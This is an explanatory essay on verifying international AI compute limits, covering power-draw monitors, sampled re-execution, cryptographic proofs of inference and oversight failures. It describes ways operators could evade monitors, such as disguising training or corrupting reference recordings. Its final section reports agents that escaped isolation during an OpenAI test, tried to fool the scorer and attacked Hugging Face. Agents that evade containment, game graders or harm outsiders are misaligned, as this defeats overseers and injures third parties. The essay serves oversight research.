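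Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a sensor that an inspector could own: a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current without touching the circuit. They clamped it around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and took 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. They then trained a classifier to sort the recordings into training, inference and everything else. The classifier was right 97 percent of the time on models it had not seen before. The weight update was the easiest step to recognize, because the chip's power draw dips briefly and deeply during it.

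They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth until Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule aimed specifically at the dip. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. But the classifier did worse on new disguises than on new models, and an inspector cannot collect examples of a disguise that nobody has thought of yet.

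*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) avoids the need for such examples. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from a chip while it idled, trained a model or ran a finished one. A one-class model, a program that learns what one kind of data looks like and flags everything else, then learned only from the permitted work (idling and running a finished model), with no examples of training, disguised or not.

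The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short windows of current recorded during prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had hidden with five evasion strategies. In another test, it monitored the current continuously while the chip alternated between declared inference and hidden training. It detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared inference.

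In the inspection game, this is close to the best case for an overseer. The sensor runs continuously, so *q* is 1, and *d* was near 1 for the disguises that Kimpson tried. The inspector also doesn't need to know as much about AI as the operator does.

The experiment was small, though, and 188 detections without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.6 percent. Kimpson also tried only five disguises, and a real operator could buy the same sensor and practice in private until it found another that worked.

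### What the monitor treats as normal

The monitor compares each new stretch of current with a reference recording of permitted work, so it fails if that recording is bad. In one of Kimpson's two tests of bad recordings, the reference left out idling, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time that the chip was supposed to be idle. Inspectors would notice such an obvious failure and make a better recording.

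The other failure can occur without any alarm. If the operator runs training while the inspectors make the reference recording, the monitor learns to treat training as normal. It can then miss hidden training later while raising no alarm on declared work. Inspectors therefore cannot tell from the absence of alarms whether the operator is honest or corrupted the reference recording.

To get a monitor that detects training, the overseer therefore first needs a recording from a period when it knows, by some other means, that no training is taking place. Inspectors could make this recording on their own chip, with software they loaded themselves, but Gargiulo and Kulp caution that nobody has yet shown that results from their one H200 carry over to other chips. If inspectors record at the operator's site instead, they have to understand what the operator has installed there. They would probably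 have to repeat the recording whenever the list of approved models or the software that runs them changed, and each repeat would give a dishonest operator another chance to cheat.

As a positive control, inspectors could run a training job of their own on the chip after making the reference and see whether the alarm sounds. If it doesn't, the reference is no good. This test takes little time or expertise, but an alarm would show only that the monitor recognizes that particular kind of training.

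The sensors also have to stay where the inspectors put them. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator would need physical access to the chips and probably people or equipment on site all the time.

### Eleven hundred false alarms an hour

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a nuisance for a single chip. If a data center had 10,000 chips, each with its own monitor, the same rate would produce

10,000 / 8.8 ≈ 1,100 false alarms an hour.

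If each took ten minutes to investigate, a site where nothing was wrong would need more than 180 inspectors on duty at all times.

The real number could be very different, because the estimate rests on a single alarm. Suppose false alarms occur at random, with a long-run average of *μ* per 8.8 hours. The chance of seeing no alarms in that time is e^(−*μ*), and the chance of seeing exactly one is *μ*e^(−*μ*). At the usual 95 percent confidence level, one observed alarm is compatible with any *μ* from about 0.025 to 5.6, or from one alarm every two weeks to one every 95 minutes. For 10,000 chips, the range is about 30 to 6,300 alarms an hour, which would require from five inspectors on duty to more than 1,000.

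A small further test would narrow this down. At Kimpson's rate, 100 chips doing permitted work for nine hours would produce about 100 alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 percent. The test should use the kinds of work real data centers do, since an unusual but permitted job may set off far more alarms than the jobs in the experiment did.

Inspectors would not have to investigate every alarm. Training a large model keeps many chips busy for days, so inspectors could ignore a single alarm and respond only if the same chip raised another within a minute. If false alarms were independent, this would cut them from 1,100 an hour to about two. They probably aren't independent, because an unfamiliar job would cause false alarms on every chip that ran it. Many chips would then raise alarms together, as they would during a forbidden training run.

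One meter for a whole building would avoid the multiplication. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, 2026) models a site where thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. The paper concludes that a meter outside the operator's control can detect this rhythm and that hiding it is expensive. But the result comes from a simulated data center and applies only to training in which the chips are synchronized.

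With either kind of meter, somebody has to decide how many alarms justify a visit. An agreement could fix the number in advance, so the monitor would remain a tripwire. Otherwise, inspectors would have to decide each time alarms went off whether to believe the operator's explanation.

### How much work a power meter can miss

Power readings are much less useful for showing how *much* computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, assume a perfect meter and ask how many hidden operations it would fail to rule out. They start from

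power = *r* × *F* + *P*₀,

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy that each operation takes, and *P*₀ is everything else, such as cooling and the power an idle chip draws. The meter shows only the total. But *r* is not fixed. It depends on the number format, the voltage and even the values that the chip is multiplying, so a lot of cheap operations can use the same energy as a few expensive ones.

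Suppose a declared job could have used anywhere from 60 to 100 kilowatt-hours. If it used only 60, the operator could use another 40 for something else and the total would still look plausible.

Kimpson and colleagues report *β*, the most hidden work the meter cannot rule out, divided by all the work the machine could have done in the same time in the declared number format. On NVIDIA A100 chips, *β* was 1.16 in the worst case, so the meter puts almost no useful limit on hidden work. *β* can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a format that the chip processes faster. The worst case is deliberately pessimistic. It sets every unknown to the value that most helps a cheat, and it may be that no real schedule of work could achieve all those values at once. But Kimpson and colleagues also found a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41% of what the machine could have done in the declared format.

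If the verifier could also repeat the declared work under known operating conditions, it would learn how much energy the work should take. With the tightest restrictions Kimpson and colleagues considered, *β* fell to 0.059, about the same as the 6 percent error that Dean and Larsen hope auditors could achieve.

All of these figures assume that the declared work really ran. A power meter cannot confirm that, because it measures only energy.

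### Repeating a sample of the work

A verifier can check whether the declared work ran by running some of it again. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper from June, describes a system for doing this between rival states. Cankaya assumes that each side has some of the best hackers in the world, that the operator wants to cheat, and that the verifier wants to steal the operator's secrets.

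In this system, the operator's chips sit in groups that can communicate with the outside only over monitored cables. For inference, a group could be as small as a few hundred chips. A network tap on each cable copies the traffic and turns it into hashes, the kind of cryptographic commitment that Harack and colleagues favor. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data and a manifest identifying each stretch of traffic, for example as the answer to a particular customer's request.

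Later the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to bring the matching data into a sealed computing environment inside its own building. Computers there check the data against the hashes and the manifest, run the declared model again on the same input, and compare the result with the recorded output. An operator who was training while claiming to serve customers would need records of answers that the declared model would have given. Producing those takes most of the computing that serving customers would have taken, so only the chips' spare time is left for training.

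The environment contains at least two computers, one that the operator trusts and one that the verifier trusts. Both do the check, and no result leaves the building unless they agree. This is because the operator's computer alone could report a match that never happened, while the verifier's alone could secretly send out the model's weights. The operator also gets an exact copy of everything sent to the verifier, which it can compare with its own calculation.

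Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever trust a single chip that both had examined, although using one would be simpler. Researchers have hidden a flaw in a chip by changing only the traces of other elements in its silicon, and even an electron microscope could hardly reveal it. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, the parts that both sides must inspect do no computing. The device that copies the traffic, for example, can be two strands of glass fiber fused together.

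The trusted computers can also be quite simple. They would pass the heavy work to ordinary, untrusted AI chips, giving them the inputs but not the output that the operator claimed. A compromised chip could not then fake a match, because it would not have the claimed output to copy.

This arrangement suits the United States and China better than the smaller members of a joint project. Cankaya treats any chip as untrustworthy unless the side relying on it made and assembled it at home. Few countries have the factories to do that, so the others would have to borrow a trusted computer from an ally, which might have reasons to overlook a breach if it belonged to the same project.

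Even when an operator is honest, repeating a computation does not always give exactly the same result. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organization FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, explains that chips can get slightly different results by adding the same numbers in a different order. A small difference may change a word in the model's answer. The method in *DiFR* reduces the problem by having the operator and the verifier use the same random seed, which is the starting number for a model's random choices. With the same seed, few answers count as valid.

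Some mismatches will remain, and a mismatch does not show what caused it. Cankaya says it could be a cosmic ray flipping a bit, a fault in the checking software or deliberate cheating. Accusing the operator every time would soon wreck the agreement with false alarms, but if inspectors always accept that the equipment malfunctioned, cheats will blame the equipment. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that ends in a finding of either error or malice. The paper does not work out those steps, in which the inspectors would have to judge the operator's conduct.

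### What random checks can find

Repeating all the work would require a second data center, so the verifier has to rely on samples. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the recorded work is false. A single random check misses it with probability 1 − *f*. If the checks are independent, *n* of them all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

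If 1 percent of the jobs are false, 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This is true whether there are a million jobs or a billion, provided that the operator cannot predict which ones the verifier will choose. That chance of detection is a strong deterrent to a state that wants to avoid being caught even once.

But the fraction that matters may be much smaller than 1 percent. On a site with 100,000 H100s, 1 percent of a year's work is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a dozen training runs at the MIRI draft's limit. One such run would take about 0.08 percent. To keep a 95 percent chance of catching it, the verifier needs roughly 3/*f* checks, or a little under 4,000 over the year. That is still few for an automated system that Cankaya expects to screen millions of jobs a day. If jobs differ in size, the verifier should choose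 large ones with higher probability, as Dean and Larsen do with research projects.

The formula also assumes that a check on a false record always exposes it. If a check exposes a false record with probability *d*, the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ. With *d* at one half and 1 percent of records false, the 300 checks would catch at least one false record only 78 percent of the time.

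The formula also doesn't account for work that the operator never declared. If the forbidden run takes place in an undeclared cluster, every record from the declared one may be true. In that case *f* is zero, and the chance of detection is 1 − 1ⁿ, which is zero however large *n* is.

Undeclared work could also run on chips behind the taps, as long as it sent nothing suspicious over the cables. Power sensors can help detect this work because it uses electricity whether or not the operator records it. Repeating the declared work makes the power readings more informative, as the fall in *β* from 1.16 to 0.059 shows. Cankaya would also let the verifier ask without warning what is in the chips' memory.

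### Whether to start with inference

Many researchers want to start with the rule that allows only inference and work on checking permitted training later. Lui's December essay *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (2026) cites AI 2040, a plan that explicitly recommends this order.

One argument for this approach is that serving customers is easier to monitor than training. A group of chips that serves customers can be small and sends out little more than text, so a tap can keep up with it. Training spreads over a whole cluster and moves huge amounts of data between chips. According to Cankaya, inspectors would need either a much larger monitored area or taps on the fastest internal links. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and useful to companies, which want to know that nobody has tampered with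 their models. Companies may therefore pay for some of the equipment long before any government signs a treaty. Some researchers hope to prove which version is running with cryptography rather than by repeating the computation.

Lui objects to betting entirely or mostly on inference-only checks, both technically and politically. She does not argue that they are useless, or that researchers should turn to checks on training instead. Inference-only checks could support a coordinated worldwide pause on training. Checking that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations, is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

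That difference affects what governments could agree to. If the only working equipment can tell training from inference but cannot measure training, negotiators must choose between stopping all training on the monitored chips and leaving it unchecked. The equipment would be no use to a government that would accept a slowdown but not a complete halt. A complete halt would also stop developers from retraining a model after finding a dangerous fault in it, unless they got an exception. Inspectors would then need to check that the permitted run did only what its sponsors had promised, which is the harder problem that the simple rule was meant to postpone.

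It would be a mistake to treat the equipment as almost finished, whichever order researchers choose.

Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring inference and enforcing rules on it. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but Ansari rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists "only being used for inference and not training" among the claims that verification could make provable, and says pilots are under way. Amodo develops verification equipment, so it has an interest in the technology's success.

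Cankaya wants a system that technicians can add to existing data centers within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the chips and ideally less than 1 percent. Most of the components exist, but Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic as fast as the taps would need. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that a related set of measures would take around a year to install. These include wiping the chips' memory every few minutes so that a half-trained model cannot survive. The paper also estimates that developers would need at least another year to find training methods that work under such constraints, unless AI was rapidly speeding up their research. AI is already doing a growing share of that research, so the estimate of an extra year looks doubtful.

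In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that if states agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to switch off their data centers and check on each other with satellites and inspectors. An overseer needs little expertise to see that a large data center is switched off. But a shutdown would also stop all the permitted uses of AI, so operators would have a strong reason to help finish the equipment that would let them switch the chips back on.

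## Cryptographic proof that an approved model was used

To repeat a sample of the work, inspectors need a second set of chips, a copy of the model and a sealed room for both. A cryptographic proof could make all of these unnecessary. The operator attaches a file to an answer to show that an approved model produced it, and the inspector checks the file on an ordinary computer without seeing the model.

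Cryptographic proof is the strongest case for narrow checks, because it lets an inspector with one laptop check a precise claim made by an operator with 100,000 chips and be almost certain of the result.

### Checking what the inspector cannot see

Suppose a color-blind inspector holds two balls that look identical to her, and a colleague says one is red and the other green. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. If the colors differ, he will be right every time. If they don't, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about 1 in a million.

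Cryptographers call this an interactive proof. A prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true, and the verifier responds with random challenges. The proof has *completeness* if an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. It has *soundness* if a prover, whatever it does, has only a tiny chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. (Arms inspectors use "complete" differently, to describe a declaration that leaves nothing out.) The test with the balls also has *zero knowledge*, because the inspector learns that the colors differ and nothing else, not even which ball is red.

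In the notation of the inspection game, one coin toss exposes a lie with probability *d* = 0.5, and 20 tosses bring *d* very close to 1. The inspector only has to keep the coin hidden, and she doesn't need to see color any better than before.

### A worked example

Proofs about AI models rely heavily on the sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. It lets a verifier confirm the total of a long list of numbers without adding them up. Take the formula

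*g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 2*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁,

where each variable can be 0 or 1. The four possible values are *g*(0,0) = 0, *g*(0,1) = 0, *g*(1,0) = 1 and *g*(1,1) = 3. The prover claims, correctly, that they add up to 4.

The prover first adds over *x*₂ only and leaves *x*₁ open:

*g*(*x*₁, 0) + *g*(*x*₁, 1) = *x*₁ + 3*x*₁ = 4*x*₁.

It sends the verifier this expression, 4*x*₁. The verifier sets *x*₁ to 0 and then 1, gets 0 and 4, and sees that they add up to the claimed total.

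A liar could also send an expression that adds up, so the verifier now picks a random value for *x*₁. Both sides do all their arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number, here 101, which leaves 101 values to choose from. Such a set of numbers is called a finite field, *F*, and its size is written |*F*|. If the verifier picks 5, the prover's expression gives 4 × 5 = 20, so the prover has to show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 20. It sends *g*(5, *x*₂) = 10*x*₂ + 5, and the verifier checks that 5 + 15 = 20.

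The verifier then picks a random value for *x*₂, say 7, and the prover's latest expression gives 75. The verifier calculates *g*(5, 7) = 2 × 5 × 7 + 5 = 75 itself and accepts the claim because the two values match.

Suppose the prover claims that the total is 5. It must send an expression whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, such as 3*x*₁ + 1. Two different lines cross at most once, and this one crosses the true line, 4*x*₁, at *x*₁ = 1. If the verifier happens to pick 1, the lie goes undetected and the prover can answer honestly from then on. If the verifier picks 5, the prover's line gives 16 where the true value is 20, and the prover has to lie again. It could send 8*x*₂ + 4, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 16, but this line meets the true line, 10*x*₂ + 5, only at *x*₂ = 50. Unless the verifier picks 50, it will detect the lie when it calculates *g* itself.

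The prover therefore has two chances to be lucky, each of at most 1 in 101. Its overall chance of success is no more than

2/|*F*| = 2/101, or about 2 percent.

Real systems use much larger fields. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for openly available models that draws these challenges from a field with about 2¹²⁴ elements. With a field that large, a prover in this example would have about a 1 in 10³⁷ chance of cheating successfully. The bound depends on the size of the field, so extra chips or cleverness do not help the prover.

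Four numbers are easy to add without help, but with 30 variables there are more than a billion values to add. The prover has to work through all of them, while the verifier checks 30 short messages and calculates *g* once.

The protocol suits AI models because most of their running time goes to multiplying matrices, and each entry in a matrix product is a sum. For other steps, such as rounding, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

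With a company's AI model, the verifier can't calculate *g* in the last step, because *g* depends on the model's secret weights. The prover therefore commits to the weights beforehand, and later proves what value they give at the chosen point. A live exchange about every answer would also be impractical, so the prover gets each challenge by putting everything it has sent so far through a hash function, which turns any data into a short, random-looking string. If the prover changes a message to suit the challenge, the challenge changes too.

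### What FlashProve can prove

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that the company's Frontier Red Team built with outside cryptographers and released on November 2. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with AI pacing requirements. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) lists several uses, including letting regulators make sure that a provider serves only approved models.

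The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which takes about 39 minutes to make and can be used for about 16 million requests. The provider can then produce a proof for each request, and the user needs only that proof and the commitment to check that the answer came from those weights. The proof reveals nothing about the weights.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available Meta model that has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. One H100 GPU can prove about 110 tokens a second when it handles 24 requests together, but only about 17 a second for a single request. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster.

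Sable makes a different set of compromises:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights | About 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What one proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one | 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core |
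| GPU time compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

The two overheads use different baselines, so the table doesn't show that Sable has the lower overhead. Each Sable proof also leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, but the weights of the most capable models usually aren't.

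Proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time, so no large provider would prove every answer. But FlashProve can produce proofs after the answers have gone out, so an inspector could pick answers at random for the provider to prove, as in the system that repeats computations. If the provider had to prove one answer in a thousand, its GPU time would rise by 7 to 9.5 percent.

The limit of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, is more serious. It is enough for a short question but not for an AI agent that spends hours reading and writing code. The limit applies to a first prototype, and Sable already handles texts 16 times as long.

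By default, a FlashProve proof also covers only one token, showing that it was the one the committed model rated most likely to come next. Most services pick at random among several likely tokens, and FlashProve doesn't check that choice. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg points out that if a provider cuts a reply short, FlashProve accepts what is left as a complete reply.

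Checking one token at a time makes it easier to substitute a similar model. Suppose a forbidden model chooses the same next token as the approved one 90 percent of the time. A proof for one token would expose the substitution with probability *d* = 0.1, even if the cryptography is sound. Thirty such checks on randomly chosen answers would catch it about 96 percent of the time.

An honest provider can also fail to produce a proof. A proof needs exact arithmetic, without the small rounding differences that can occur when a computation is repeated, so FlashProve converts the model into a version that uses only whole numbers. On two sets of test text, this version's most likely next token differed from the 16-bit original's at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that such systems prove the behavior of a substitute model, and that a provider who honestly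 ran the original will sometimes have an answer it cannot prove. Inspectors who treated every missing proof as a violation would accuse many honest providers.

A provider could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to its customers. Solberg requires that, and the converted models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests. Song would instead check random pieces of the ordinary computation and allow for rounding errors. At Song's default settings, though, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every answer without failing the check. To lower that to a tenth of the computation, the provider would have to prove 2,073 samples per answer instead of 315, which takes 6.6 times as much work. Inspectors who want an exact check would probably do better to insist on the whole-number version.

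### Questions outside the proof

A valid proof shows that a particular set of weights produces a particular output for a particular input. It would be just as valid if the output were instructions for a cyberattack. Someone still has to decide, without help from the proof, which models are safe enough to approve.

An approved model may also behave very differently under different instructions. Companies usually add a hidden system prompt before the user's question. Solberg requires the verifier to see the entire input, including this prompt, because otherwise the proof would be about a different input from the one the verifier sees. A regulator that approves a model would therefore also have to decide which instructions and tools the approval covers.

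Someone also has to check that the committed weights are the ones the evaluators tested, because a company could let evaluators test a cautious model and commit to another. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment and check that it matches. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights, so outsiders cannot do that.

But the evaluators could demand proofs for a sample of the answers they get during testing. If those proofs match the commitment the company uses for its customers, the evaluators have probably tested the right model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes confirming this as a problem that outside evaluators already face. The company would have to repeat the check whenever it updated the model or used up the 16 million requests. A match would not show that the model behaves the same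 way outside testing, since a model that recognizes a test can act differently with the same weights.

The overseer also needs a trustworthy source for the commitment. Solberg proposes a public registry, and warns that the company serving the model must never supply the commitment or the tables the calculation uses. A company that supplied its own tables could alter what the model does without changing its weights.

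Finally, the proofs cover only the answers that the company presents. Song says that a FlashProve-Next proof shows that the company has a valid record of the computation, but does not identify which GPU did the work. A company could supply valid proofs for every customer's answer and still train a forbidden model on other chips. As with repeated computations, inspectors would have to look for that training by other means, and the proofs would help only by accounting for some of the chips' time.

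### A prover that is better at mathematics

In the sumcheck example, the prover's chance of cheating was at most 2 in 101, no matter how much it knew. That guarantee weakens when the prover uses a hash function to commit to the weights and generate the challenges. Solberg guarantees only that no efficient prover can make the verifier accept a false statement, except with small probability. "Efficient" rules out provers that can do certain calculations mathematicians believe are too hard for anyone.

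Computing power is the smaller worry. A prover that makes its own challenges can retry in private until it gets one that lets a false proof pass, so its chance of success grows with the number of attempts. Solberg puts the chance for Sable at no more than 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt. A prover that made 10²⁴ attempts, one for every operation in the largest training run the MIRI draft would allow, would have at most about a 1 in 10 million chance of success.

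A prover could also look for two models with the same hash, commit to the approved one, and later switch to the other. With a 256-bit hash, finding such a pair by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, a site with 100,000 H100s would need more than 100 billion years, even if each attempt took only one operation.

The greater danger is a shortcut that nobody else knows about, and in July 2026 AI helped find one for attacking HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such a scheme marks a message so that anyone can check who sent it, but only the sender can make the mark. A team including researchers in Leiden and Amsterdam designed HAWK to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate for an American standard. Its security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

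Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's researchers used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK. The attack uses a symmetry in the lattice that earlier attacks had not used, and it effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. A key that would have taken 2¹²⁸ steps to break would instead take 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The model worked for about 60 hours, which cost around $100,000. According to The Hacker News (2026), the code that Anthropic published recovers a secret key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, in an expected 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores.

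No working system depended on HAWK, and FlashProve doesn't use it. But specialists had examined the scheme for two years without finding this attack, which a company with a very capable model found in days. An overseer who relies on the judgment of outside cryptographers should expect an organization with powerful AI to know about some weaknesses before those cryptographers do.

Anthropic published its attack, but a project that wanted to cheat would keep such a discovery secret, and its false proofs would pass every check. A broken hash function might leave no trace, whereas most of the other tripwires fail in ways that leave something an inspector might find, such as a hidden building or an odd power reading.

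FlashProve addresses part of this worry well by basing its security on a hash function, BLAKE2b, instead of on lattices or other structured mathematics that many cryptographic systems use. Razzaq reports that Anthropic expects this to protect it against quantum computers too. HAWK was broken through a symmetry, and designers of hash functions try hard to leave no symmetry for an attacker to use. Cryptographers have also been studying BLAKE2b since 2012, much longer than they had studied HAWK.

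Anthropic's other result from July gives some idea of the difference. The model made an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, 200 to 800 times faster. AES, like a hash function, scrambles data over many rounds, and the attack works only on a version with seven rounds, while the real AES-128 has ten. A speedup of that size removes 8 to 10 bits of strength, far less than HAWK lost. This is only one result from one model on one cipher, though, and later models may do better.

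An overseer can also guard against unexpected weaknesses in a hash function. It could demand longer hashes, or require two commitments made with unrelated hash functions, so that a cheat would need a single forgery that defeats both. If an overseer checks a proof today and somebody breaks the hash function in 2030, the proof was still good evidence when the overseer accepted it. The provider has more reason to worry about later attacks, because an attack on stored proofs might reveal the weights they were supposed to hide.

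Even with a perfect hash function, a mistake in the protocol could let a prover cheat. In the field with 101 elements, for example, 150 and 49 are the same number, because 150 leaves a remainder of 49 when divided by 101. A prover could swap one for the other unless the protocol also required it to prove that no number exceeded a set limit. Solberg adds such limits to every step of Sable. A verifier with little training in cryptography would probably never notice a missing one.

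To guard against such mistakes, the FlashProve team wrote its main security arguments in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They did this partly because Claude helped to build the system, and people can find it hard to audit Claude's choices. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Lean code makes up about 95 percent of the published material, nearly 400 megabytes. No person could read that much carefully, but a small, well-tested program can check it, which again lets the weaker party verify work it could not have done.

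The computer confirms only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. It cannot confirm that BLAKE2b is as hard to break as people think, or that the theorem covers what an overseer needs. Pogorelec notes that FlashProve exists in three versions, the paper, the Lean protocol and the code that actually runs, and that the team doesn't promise that they match. The team provides a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one written in C++ for everyday use. The two have agreed on every test proof so far, but they might still disagree on a proof that somebody designed for that purpose. A cautious overseer could run both. The program that makes the proofs has no such formal backing, but a bug there is mainly the provider's problem, since it would produce proofs that fail or that reveal something about the weights.

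A person still has to read the theorem's statement and definitions and decide whether they describe the right promise. A small country could hire a few good cryptographers to do this for a limited time, which takes much less effort than following everything an AI company does. The country would have more trouble finding out whether the company's own models can already break BLAKE2b.

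## Isolation that failed at OpenAI, and METR's attempt to judge Anthropic as a whole

Isolation demands much less of an overseer than cryptography does, because any forbidden contact is a breach, whatever the AI systems were trying to do. In the summer of 2026, isolation failed at OpenAI, and METR sent investigators to reconstruct what had happened. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's much broader argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The two cases involved different companies, evidence and amounts of time, but they still allow a fairly close comparison between checking one limit and judging overall conduct.

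### Ten weeks from the first note to the disclosure

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an AI agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to exploit that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. They ran without some of the safeguards on OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to measure their full ability.

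On July 8 an agent set up a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used it over the next five days to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

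The isolation had first failed two months earlier. OpenAI gives the following sequence in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to ExploitGym and a message board, but the run continues |
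| July 5 | After an outage, a second alert leads OpenAI to take the affected service offline and rebuild it, which clears the board |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a wider investigation |
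| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents four days before OpenAI realized that the agents were its own. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI identified the agents as its own 69 days after the first note and nine days after the break-in began.

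OpenAI's monitoring detected the problem on June 27, two weeks before the attack, and the responders correctly worked out that agents were using a message board. But OpenAI reports that the on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A different group handled the July 5 incident, and its leaders either did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

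If OpenAI had required staff to stop the test whenever agents made contact, staff would have had nothing to decide on June 27. Instead, people who had seen a breach had to judge whether it was serious. This was probably easy to misjudge, because OpenAI had told the agents to hack and so signs of hacking looked normal. Similarly, a power monitor wouldn't flag training if somebody had trained a model during its reference recording. In the inspection game, *d* therefore has to include the chance that people who see a violation treat it as one.

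A simple random check would probably have found the new board too. If OpenAI launched 40,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 3 percent of the total, and a random sample of 100 would have had about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Such an agent would have been easy to recognize, since one wrote "We've found other agents!" in its recorded reasoning when it found the board. OpenAI later identified most of the agents involved with a plain text search for the board's location, but it could run that search only after it knew where the board was.

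### What six days at OpenAI could establish

METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who worked with Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth.

The investigators could reconstruct what happened from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The message board had about 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of larger files. Each transcript contained the actions and written reasoning of a single agent. By tracing messages back to the agents that wrote and read them, they could follow how the attack grew out of the attempts to cheat on the test.

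On its first visit, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. METR objected that these were incomplete. In August OpenAI supplied a second set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first. It had chosen these only because the agents had interacted with the board. METR says both return visits substantially deepened its understanding, and it revised its report after each. An investigator who had accepted the first selection would have seen mostly the agents that did the most harm, and would have learned much less about how so many others came to join them.

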